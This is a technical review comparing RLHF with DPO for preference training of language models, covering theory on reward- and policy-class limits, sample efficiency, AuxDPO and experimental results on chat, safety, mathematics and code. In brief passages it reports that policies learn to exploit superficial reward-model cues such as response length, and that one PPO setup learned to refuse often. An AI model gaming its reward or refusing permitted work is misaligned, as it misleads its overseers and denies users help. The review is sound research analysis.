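A separate reward model helps when it is easier to learn which responses people prefer than to learn to write them. It hurts when the reward model is too limited to represent people's preferences but the policy is not. If both models are flexible enough and data are unlimited, it makes no difference. With limited data, most of the theory favours RLHF, but the proofs cover very simple settings and the most direct tests used small models.

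### Four cases with unlimited data

A reward model of a given size can represent only some rewards, called the reward class, and a policy network can represent only some policies, called the policy class. Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO in cases that differ in whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and training that finds the exact optimum. They judge each method by how well its policy scores on the penalised objective, calculated with the true reward.

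| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too limited |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimal policy** | Tie | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy class too limited** | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

When neither the policy class nor the reward class is too limited, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, as the earlier equivalence result shows. When only the policy class is too limited, RLHF still finds the best policy in the class, but DPO may not. When only the reward class is too limited, DPO recovers the optimal policy, while RLHF optimises its policy against the wrong reward.

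### When only the policy is too limited

An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how DPO can perform worse than RLHF. Suppose A and B each have a reward of 1 and C has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 0.1$. The policy has one adjustable number, $t$, and gives A, B and C probabilities in the ratio $t : 1/t : 1$. It can therefore make A more probable than C only by making B less probable than C.

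RLHF learns that C is bad and then optimizes $t$. The objective reaches its maximum of 0.890 when the policy answers A 99.995% of the time. Answering B that often does equally well. Giving up one good response incurs some KL penalty, but it is the only way to avoid C.

DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. Comparisons where A beats C push $t$ up, those where B beats C push it down, and ties between A and B push it toward 1. These effects balance at $t = 1$, where the policy still answers C one time in three and the objective is 0.667. An unrestricted policy would split its answers between A and B and reach 0.959.

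Fresh responses do not always solve this problem. Shi and colleagues prove this for $\beta = 1$, rewards of 12, 12 and 0, and a limit on $t$. Online DPO returns to the reference policy even with the PILAF sampler, which is designed to bring DPO's gradient close to RLHF's. Whenever the policy starts to favour A, the combined effect of the ties between A and B and B's wins over C moves it back towards the reference policy. Online DPO achieves an objective value of 8.0, compared with 9.9 for RLHF.

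### When only the reward model is too limited

The same restriction hurts RLHF if it applies to the reward model instead. Suppose the policy can be anything, but the reward model must score C halfway between A and B. The comparisons again offset each other, and the best fit gives all three responses the same reward. With equal rewards, the second stage of RLHF leaves the reference policy unchanged, and the objective stays at 0.667. DPO does not use the reward model and reaches 0.959.

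### When both are too limited

RLHF and DPO perform equally well, however poor the fit, if the reward model can represent exactly the same reward gaps as the policy's implicit reward. Both methods fit the same set of rewards to the same comparisons, and the policy whose implicit reward equals the fitted reward is also the best policy for that reward.

Online DPO can beat both methods in this case. In one example, A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, with $\beta = 1$ and the same limit on $t$ as before.

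| Method | Probabilities of A, B, C | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and offline DPO | 0.592, 0.130, 0.278 | 15.6 |
| Online DPO | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 | 20.3 |

In the offline data, B keeps beating C, and the policy can fit those results only by making A less probable. Online DPO draws pairs from the current policy, so it compares B with C less often as A becomes more common.

If one class is larger than the other, either method can win. In one of the paper's examples, A and B are again equally good, but the reward model can represent only one reward, which wrongly puts A above B. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.729 to 0.667, because favouring A happens to make C less common. In another example, a more flexible reward model exaggerates the true reward gaps, and RLHF moves the policy too far. The resulting loss is less than 0.00001, so the example proves only that such a reversal is possible.

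Shi and colleagues conclude that the method with the better reward, explicit or implicit, produces the better policy. "Better" cannot mean a closer fit to the comparisons, because in the first of these examples RLHF's reward fits them worse than DPO's implicit reward but leads to a better policy.

Their appendix derives a more useful measure. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r_\phi$ the learned reward and $\pi_\phi$ the best policy for the learned reward. If the policy class contains $\pi_\phi$, improving the true objective means reducing

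$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')-r_\phi(y)+r_\phi(y')\big)^2\Big],$$

with the distribution of pairs held fixed at each step. The reward gaps therefore need to be accurate on the responses that the trained policy will write. Ordinary reward-model training instead fits preference probabilities on whatever responses are in the dataset.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested the four cases on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. The strong reward model was the true reward itself, and for the weak one they trained only the last layer block and the output layer.

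The results matched the theory. RLHF did better when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. When both were weak, RLHF did worse, which the paper attributes to the reward model being more limited than the policy. When both were strong, RLHF's advantage grew as the rewards were scaled from 0.4 to 4 times their original size, as expected from the approximation behind the PILAF sampler.

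DPO's advantage over RLHF with a weak reward model is hard to interpret. The DPO runs used exact preference probabilities from the true reward, including on the policy's new responses, while RLHF used a reward model trained on a fixed dataset. In practice, online DPO usually gets its labels from a reward model too, so a weak one would also hurt it.

For stability, the RLHF experiments trained the policy by regression instead of PPO, matching its implicit reward gaps to the reward model's gaps on fresh pairs. The team repeated each run with three random seeds but did not tune the settings extensively. The tests support the predicted direction of each effect, but they don't establish how large it would be in a modern chat model.

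### DPO can depend on which pairs people compare

When the policy class is too limited, the DPO solution also depends on how often people compare each pair. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this by rewriting the DPO loss. Let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$, $p^*_{y,y'}$ the true probability that people prefer $y$, and $p_{y,y'}(\hat r)$ the probability that an implicit reward $\hat r$ predicts. With the true preference probabilities in place of individual labels, DPO chooses the implicit reward in its class that minimises

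$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{y,y'}\,\big\|\,p_{y,y'}(\hat r)\big).$$

If the policy can express the true reward, DPO can reduce the error on every pair to zero at once, and it does not matter how often each pair appears in the data. Otherwise, DPO has to accept larger errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the pair counts determine how much weight each error gets. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy can express.

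Their example again has three responses, A, B and C, and a policy that gives them probabilities in the ratio $t : 1/t : 1$. The rewards are now 2, 3 and 1, so B is the best response. Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A usually beats C, so DPO raises $t$ to fit those comparisons, and this also makes B less probable. The next table shows the calculation for $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that gives each response a probability of one third.

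| Method | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and C | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 2.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 2.42 |

In the second row, DPO reverses people's preference between A and B, and its policy is worse than the one it started from. This happens even though every label is correct and the data are unlimited. The reference policy also gives every response the same probability, which rules out poor coverage as the cause.

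RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward in this way. The reference policy is available and has no KL penalty, so a policy with a lower average reward than it would have a lower objective and could not be the optimum. This guarantee does not hold if the reward model has errors.

The counts also affect reward models if the true reward is outside the reward class. RLHF has an advantage here because its reward model is flexible enough to fit all three comparisons at once. With limited data, RLHF would also need enough comparisons involving B to estimate B's reward accurately.

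### AuxDPO: letting the fit include rewards the policy cannot express

Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds variables to the implicit rewards in the DPO loss. These variables can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express, so fitting that part does not have to distort the policy.

The extra variables need to be restricted, or they could explain all the preferences and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO restricts them to changes in reward that would not affect the RLHF solution. Near the reference policy, RLHF is sensitive to a change in reward $\delta$ only through the sum

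$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

If this sum is zero, adding $\delta$ to the reward gives the policy no reason to move in any direction available to it.

In the example, raising $t$ from 1 makes A more probable and B less probable by the same amount, and does not change the probability of C to first order. The sum is therefore zero whenever $\delta$ is the same for A and B. Subtracting 1 from the true rewards leaves 1, 2 and 0, which one can divide into two parts:

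$$(1,\,2,\,0) = (-0.5,\,0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The policy can represent the first part, and the extra variables can represent the second. Together they fit every comparison exactly, so the number of comparisons of each kind no longer matters. The first part also correctly makes B more probable and A less probable.

The division is accurate only when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference. With $\beta = 1$, it would give B a probability of 0.506, which is better than DPO's result in either row of the table but below RLHF's 0.664. AuxDPO can bring DPO closer to RLHF without training a separate reward model, and Gopalan and colleagues report that it consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO in language-model experiments.

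### When no reward fits the preferences

Neither a larger policy nor a separate reward model helps if people's preferences do not fit any reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this problem by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around a triangle of responses:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)} + \log\frac{P(B\succ C)}{P(C\succ B)} + \log\frac{P(C\succ A)}{P(A\succ C)}.$$

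Under Bradley-Terry, each term is a difference between two rewards, so the sum is zero. Wills and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the sum is zero for every triangle, some reward fits all the preferences exactly.

Circular preferences fail this test, but so can preferences with a clear order. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each three times out of four. The sum is $\log 3 + \log 3 - \log 3 \approx 1.10$. A Bradley-Terry model that fit the first two preferences exactly would predict that people choose A over C nine times out of ten. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit predicts 68% for the first two preferences and 82% for the third, when the actual rate is 75% for all three.

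Wills and colleagues separate this error from the error caused by limited model capacity, and show that a larger network can remove only the capacity error. Their analysis concerns DPO, but a standard RLHF reward model also predicts preferences from differences in reward and has the same limitation.

### Why limited data may favour a reward model

RLHF can have an advantage even when both models can represent their targets, because the reward may take fewer comparisons to learn than the policy.

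Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. Each first token has a list of $d$ features, $\psi(a)$, and the true reward is

$$r^*(a,b) = \beta\, u\cdot\psi(a) + \beta\, g(a,b).$$

The list of weights $u$ is *sparse*, meaning that only $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero. The second term depends on a feature of the whole response, defined in this construction as $g(a,b) = h(b) + w\cdot\psi(a)$, where $h(b)$ depends only on the second token and $w$ may have no zero entries.

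A reward model can read $g(a,b)$ from the finished response and has to learn only the sparse weights $u$. The policy has to choose $a$ before $b$ exists, so the best change to the logit of $a$ averages over the possible continuations:

$$u\cdot\psi(a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{g(a,b)}\big] = (u+w)\cdot\psi(a) + \text{constant}.$$

The second term on the left is a *value function*, which measures what the reference policy is likely to achieve after writing $a$. In this example, the reference policy draws $b$ from the same distribution after every $a$, so the average simplifies to the expression on the right. DPO has to learn $u + w$, which can have $d$ nonzero entries even if $u$ has only a few.

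The table shows how the average squared error in the reward gaps depends on the number of comparisons, $n$, ignoring constant factors. The numbers are for $d = 1{,}000$, $k = 50$ and $n = 10$ million.

| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with at most $k$ nonzero weights | $k\log d/n$ | 0.000035 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.0059 |
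| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.0001 |

The choice of $k$ is based on an earlier result, cited by Shi and colleagues, that effective reward models had nonzero weights for 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. At that sparsity, the best reward model has about a third of DPO's error, whereas with $k = 10$ it would have about a fourteenth.

However, the first row requires a search over possible sets of $k$ features, which is impractical when there are many. The second row is the practical method, and its guarantee is worse than DPO's in this example. That guarantee is better only when $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$, or 2,900 comparisons here. The proof that DPO cannot beat $d/n$ holds only when $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, which is a million here. The theorem therefore proves an advantage only for the impractical method, although the practical one may do better than its guarantee.

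The setting is also narrow because both methods are given the correct weight for the second token, and the second token always repeats the first in the dataset. The theorem does not extend directly to responses of three or more tokens. An estimator could in principle calculate $w$ from the reference policy and subtract it, which would make DPO's target sparse again, but ordinary DPO does not do this. More generally, a policy's target combines the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, so the policy can be complex even when the reward is simple.

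Shi and colleagues also compared a separate reward model with DPO's implicit reward on GPT-2-large, using between 1,000 and 9,000 preference pairs with labels for overall quality and for safety. Both started from the same fine-tuned model. The separate reward model did better when data were scarce, for both kinds of label. The comparison measured how well the models learned the reward, not how well the resulting policies wrote. Tang and colleagues found that accuracy on response pairs did not predict win rates, so the advantage in reward learning may not carry over to the policies' writing.

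### An earlier comparison of the error rates

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had already compared the two methods for rewards and policies built from weighted sums of features. They measure the shortfall in true reward without subtracting the KL penalty. Both methods have a shortfall from staying close to the reference policy, plus an error from limited data:

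$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}, \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}.$$

Here $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the numbers of features in the reward and the policy, and the formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors. If $\beta = \sqrt{d_P/n}$, the DPO error becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the method with fewer features to learn has the smaller error. With 10,000 comparisons, 100 reward features and 400 policy features, the errors are 0.1 for RLHF and 0.2 for DPO. For a fixed $\beta$, however, DPO's error falls faster than RLHF's as the data grow.

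In this analysis, RLHF gains an advantage from a reward with fewer features than the policy. Shi and colleagues show that a gap can arise even when the reward and policy have the same number of features, because only some of the reward's features may matter.

Nika and colleagues also consider the case where the true reward is not a weighted sum of the features. RLHF then has an extra error that more data cannot remove. DPO's extra error is at most on the order of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best policy in the class and $\pi^*$ is the best policy overall. They argue that developers can control this error by choosing $\beta$.

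That works only if the policy class is good enough. This extra error equals the gap between the best possible objective value and the best value achieved by any policy in the class, by the formula used earlier to prove that the optimum is unique. Lowering $\beta$ cannot remove that gap if no policy in the class achieves a high true reward, and it also increases the data error $d_P/(\beta n)$. This agrees with the third of the four cases, where DPO does better because its policy class contains a good solution and the reward class does not.

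### How can a reward model help if it adds no information?

RLHF's reward model is trained on the same comparisons as DPO, so it adds no information about people's preferences. It can lose some, because the second stage uses only the fitted reward, not the comparisons. Any advantage of a separate reward model must come from making the information easier to use.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2026), by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, proposes an explanation for why a separate reward model can help, which Shi and colleagues summarise and build on. Judging a response may be simpler than writing one. If so, a model can learn a good reward from fewer comparisons than it would need to learn a good policy directly. The second stage then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all the policies the network could represent.

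For example, suppose people ask for a sentence whose words are in alphabetical order. To judge a response, a model only has to check each word against the next. To write one, it has to choose early words that leave suitable words for the rest of the sentence. A small set of preference comparisons might teach a model the rule but not how to plan a sentence that follows it. RLHF can then use the learned rule to score thousands of unlabelled attempts.

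The explanation also predicts that a reward model should make little difference when a good policy is as simple to describe as the reward, because fitting the reward first then does not narrow the search. Shi and colleagues credit Swamy and colleagues with first proving that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the policy and reward model classes can express the same rewards, and report that their experiments support the explanation. They also cite results from that work as evidence that a policy needs a larger network than a reward model does.

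The main alternative explanation for RLHF's advantage is that it trains on fresh data. Online DPO does too, and it roughly matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments. But those results do not count against the value of a separate judge, because online DPO also used one. The judge was a reward model on the chat tasks and a program that checked the answers in mathematics. Checking answers with a program is an even clearer case of judging being simpler than writing.

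In one of Swamy and colleagues' experiments, on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, online DPO improved little on offline DPO. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the policy was too limited. Lanchantin and colleagues found much larger gains from online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B. The two results are compatible if the larger model could represent a good policy and the smaller one could not, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Both explanations may be right, since fresh responses are useful only if something can judge them reliably.

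### Why implicit rewards may generalise worse

A reward is useful in training only if it remains accurate on new responses. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Razin's group in which DPO learned the reward less well than a separate reward model did. The experiments used Gemma-2-2B-IT and several Qwen and Llama models, with UltraFeedback and a dataset of mathematics answers. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2026), by the same group, studies the training dynamics behind such differences.

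One reason to expect the gap is that the two models calculate rewards differently. A separate reward model processes the whole response and calculates a score from its final internal state. An implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Each log-probability depends on that token's vector as well as on the model's internal state.

Suppose the training data prefers "The answer is correct" to "The answer is wrong", and a new response is "The answer is right". If the final internal states for "correct" and "right" are similar, a reward model will give the two responses similar scores. DPO directly raises the probability of the token "correct", which may barely raise the probability of "right" or even lower it. The new response could therefore have a low implicit reward, even though it means the same as the preferred one.

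Explicit reward models can also learn superficial cues, such as response length in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to exploit them. A separate reward model is still easier to check and correct before training the policy. Developers can test it on reworded responses and retrain it on the ones it scores badly, whereas DPO's implicit reward changes whenever the policy does.

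## Which method performs better in experiments, and at what cost?

RLHF usually does somewhat better than offline DPO when developers tune it well, but it needs much more computation and is easier to get wrong. In the broadest test on identical preference data, RLHF with PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, while changing the dataset moved DPO's score by up to 9.5 points. The largest reported gains over DPO are in programming and mathematics, but many of those experiments used a program to check the answers instead of a reward model, so they show little about learning from human preferences.

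All of these experiments used fairly small models. The largest has 34 billion parameters, and most have 13 billion or fewer.

### The first comparison favoured DPO

Rafailov and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO on summaries of Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the model's choices are). At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of the original GPT-J, while the quality of DPO's declined much less.

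The same models also summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, although PPO had used extra unlabelled Reddit prompts that might have helped it generalise better.

The evidence on dialogue was much weaker because the team did not train its own PPO model for that task. They tried a public PPO model but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well as this substitute or better. The public PPO model was probably faulty, since it did not improve on the base model, so its failure is not good evidence about PPO in general.

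### In 2024, tuned PPO came out ahead

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* why DPO did so well in academic papers when ChatGPT and Claude had been trained with PPO. They compared the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming, and also tested iterative DPO, with a reward model as the judge for dialogue and safety.

A dialogue experiment used PPO, DPO and iterative DPO to train Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. A reward model that was not used in training gave PPO an average score of 0.718, iterative DPO 0.678 and DPO 0.611. GPT-4 and human judges also compared the responses directly.

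| PPO compared with | Judge | PPO won | Tie | PPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | GPT-4 | 42% | 28% | 30% |
| DPO | People | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| Iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| Iterative DPO | People | 38% | 29% | 33% |

PPO's lead over iterative DPO is small. GPT-4 judged responses to only 100 prompts, so even its 12-point margin for PPO over DPO is 1.4 standard errors. The consistency across judges is stronger evidence than any single result.

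In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the preference data. The reward model also overrated some missing responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

### The PPO settings that mattered

Xu and colleagues began with a basic version of PPO and added three changes one at a time. In the programming tasks, APPS and CodeContest, the model must write code that passes a set of tests. The APPS columns show the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the CodeContest column shows the share solved within 1,000.

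| Model | HH-RLHF score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving-average reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

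*Advantage normalisation* subtracts the average advantage in a batch and divides by the standard deviation. In these tasks a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. If half the programs pass, the raw advantages are about +5 and −5, and normalisation turns them into +1 and −1. The size of the update then no longer depends on the scale of the reward.

Larger batches help most when success is rare. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, 27% of batches of 64 attempts contain no success, leaving the model nothing to imitate. With 512 attempts, this almost never happens. Xu and colleagues recommend batches of at least 512.

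The third change replaces the frozen reference policy with a moving average of the policy's recent weights:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta,$$

where $\alpha$ is slightly below 1. The KL penalty then discourages rapid change but no longer ties the policy to its starting point. This also means that PPO is no longer solving the problem whose optimum DPO shares, because that problem has a fixed reference.

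The three changes were decisive for programming, where basic PPO made the model worse. They hardly mattered for dialogue, where basic PPO already scored 0.706, well above DPO's 0.611. Poor tuning of these settings therefore does not explain why Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite result.

The KL coefficient may better explain why the two studies disagree. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, PPO scored 0.720 with $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.718 with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.629 with $\beta = 0.2$. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 removed most of PPO's lead over DPO. The two studies also used different models, tasks and judges, so the reason for their disagreement remains uncertain.

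### Separating the algorithm from the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on equal data. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, on each of five preference datasets. DPO learned from the preference pairs directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and generated responses to the same prompts. The team then tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories.

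The table shows PPO's score minus DPO's. It leaves out factual knowledge, which barely changed.

| Dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
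| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO had a higher overall score than DPO on every dataset, and the average difference is statistically significant but small. In a later test, the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scored 61.7 instead of 62.2, so repeating an experiment can change the result by nearly as much as switching algorithms.

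The choice of preference data mattered much more than the choice of method. Across 14 datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the model before preference training, so some datasets made the model worse. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored each response separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, better reward models did little to improve the results of PPO training. Using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best of 16 responses raised the language model's scores by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 points for a 13-billion-parameter one. After PPO training, the larger reward model's advantage was only 0.6 points overall, mostly from mathematics. The reward model with the best score on a standard reward-model benchmark produced a slightly worse policy than the basic one.

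The choice of prompts could reverse the result. On a model based on Llama 3 8B, PPO scored 65.8 with the large reward model, and DPO scored 64.1. (A sentence in the paper describes DPO as better here, but the reported scores show the opposite.) Adding mathematics and programming prompts to PPO's training lowered its score to 58.9 and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. DPO never scores responses to unfamiliar prompts, so it cannot fail in this way.

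Ivison and colleagues' PPO used advantage normalisation, but with a frozen reference policy and batches of only 64. It still beat DPO, so the large batches and moving reference policy that helped with competitive programming aren't always necessary.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments mostly use GRPO instead of PPO, because GRPO does not need a value function. The most informative study on chat is the one by Lanchantin and colleagues, described earlier. In that study, GRPO beat offline DPO by 22 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, but online DPO did even better.

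That lead over offline DPO is far larger than the one Ivison and colleagues found, but the two results apply to different situations. Ivison and colleagues gave both methods the same fixed set of labels and trained the reward model on them, so their result applies to a developer who has only a preference dataset. Lanchantin and colleagues started with a finished reward model that could label as many new responses as they wanted, so their result applies to a developer who already has a good reward model. In that situation, offline DPO leaves much of the available information unused, and online DPO is a serious alternative to RLHF.

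*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with several versions of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for correct answers, so none of the runs were RLHF.

At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO solved 34.0% of the problems and the best version of GRPO solved 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, GRPO solved 58.0% and DPO solved 49.1%. Li did not run GRPO on the two larger models, so the study does not show whether GRPO's lead grows or disappears with size.

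The lead at 1.5 billion parameters did not carry over to the harder MATH benchmark, where GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. GSM8K scores depended partly on whether the model wrote its answer in the required format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict marking but 62.9% when the marking program accepted other formats.

Two other versions of GRPO did much worse, scoring 39.6% and 5.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Choosing the wrong reinforcement-learning loss therefore lowered the score far more than choosing DPO did.

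Li also tested 19 alternatives to the DPO loss, and none was significantly better. This is weak evidence that they all perform equally well, because each had only five runs. The best scored 4.1 points above DPO, and even that difference was too small to pass the strict significance test. SimPO, which drops the reference policy, came last at 1.5 billion parameters but first among the five methods tested at 7 billion, so results on small models may not hold for larger ones.

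The 2026 review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* still relies on the two 2024 studies to compare PPO and DPO. It cites Ivison and colleagues as showing that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good. Their results don't support this, because PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best dataset, and by no more than that on any other.

### Chat and safety

On general chat, RLHF's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Ivison and colleagues found almost no average difference between PPO and DPO in instruction following. That average covers two benchmarks judged by a model and a third, IFEval, scored by a program. PPO beat DPO on both model-judged benchmarks, by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, so it must have done worse on IFEval.

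Xu and colleagues found that PPO performed much better than DPO on safety with the SafeRLHF dataset. In their main comparison, Llama 2 had a safety rate of 99.5% with PPO and 95.8% with DPO. A separate model scored helpfulness at 1.69 for PPO and −2.86 for DPO, where zero is the score of an existing safety-trained model.

However, the DPO model in this comparison was trained on filtered data. In each labelled pair, the preferred response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The filters removed all pairs where both responses were safe, which were the only pairs that rewarded helpfulness, as well as pairs where both were unsafe. An appendix reports results for PPO with the same filters.

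| Training pairs | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safety rate | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Also without pairs of two safe responses | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

With the filtered data in the last row, DPO was more helpful and slightly safer than PPO, which often learned to refuse to answer. With all the data, PPO was much better on both measures, even though only DPO had extra fine-tuning on safe responses first. With the same fine-tuning, PPO's helpfulness rose to 4.47. PPO therefore has a real advantage when the data mix good and confusing pairs, but DPO can be more helpful than the headline figures suggest.

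After four rounds, iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.9%, but its helpfulness remained poor, at around −3.

In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, PPO's average safety score was 2.3 points higher than DPO's, but this gain comes entirely from one dataset, collected from volunteers on the Chatbot Arena website. These volunteers seem to prefer more toxic responses. Training on their choices lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO, but only to 79.4 with PPO, which learned less of this apparent preference. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on average.

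### Mathematics and programming

Reinforcement learning has its clearest successes in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check whether an answer is right. Such checks remove the main uncertainty in RLHF, which is whether the reward model's scores reflect what people want. These successes show that reinforcement learning works well with a reliable reward, but a reward model trained on human choices may not be reliable enough to produce the same gains.

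Xu and colleagues' programming experiments are of this kind. PPO's reward came from the tests, and iterative DPO used the same tests to choose the winning and losing programs. The next table shows the share of introductory APPS problems that Code Llama solved within five attempts.

| Parameters | Before | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
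| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO improved the two larger models but not the smallest. Iterative DPO made all three slightly or substantially worse.

On the harder CodeContest problems, the 34-billion-parameter model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten of them. It solved 15.2% of the test problems before training, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after iterative DPO. After one epoch of ordinary DPO, it wrote meaningless fragments of code and solved none.

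The DPO pairs for CodeContest used correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset rather than programs the model wrote. The squeezing effect could explain the collapse, since it is strongest when training lowers the probability of responses the model was already unlikely to write. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The failure on APPS also does not show that the DPO loss is unsuitable for tasks whose answers can be checked. In later mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, where the model wrote all its own training responses, online DPO matched GRPO. In the APPS experiment, however, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response when the model failed to solve a problem, so their DPO training still included many responses that the model would not have written.

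Ivison and colleagues provide better evidence about RLHF itself, because their reward models learned only from preferences. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in programming and 1.3 points higher in reasoning. The PPO models were also much more likely to work through a problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this. One possible reason is that PPO can learn during training that longer working leads to higher scores, while DPO learns only from pairs of existing answers.

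The gain was larger with targeted prompts. When the team used GSM8K training questions as PPO's prompts, together with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. A developer with many questions but few preference labels can use the unlabelled questions in RLHF but not in offline DPO, which requires labelled responses for each prompt.

### Judges can change the winner

Most chat comparisons use another model as the judge, and small changes to the judge can reverse the result. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare DPO's summaries directly with PPO's. DPO won 47% of the time when they asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

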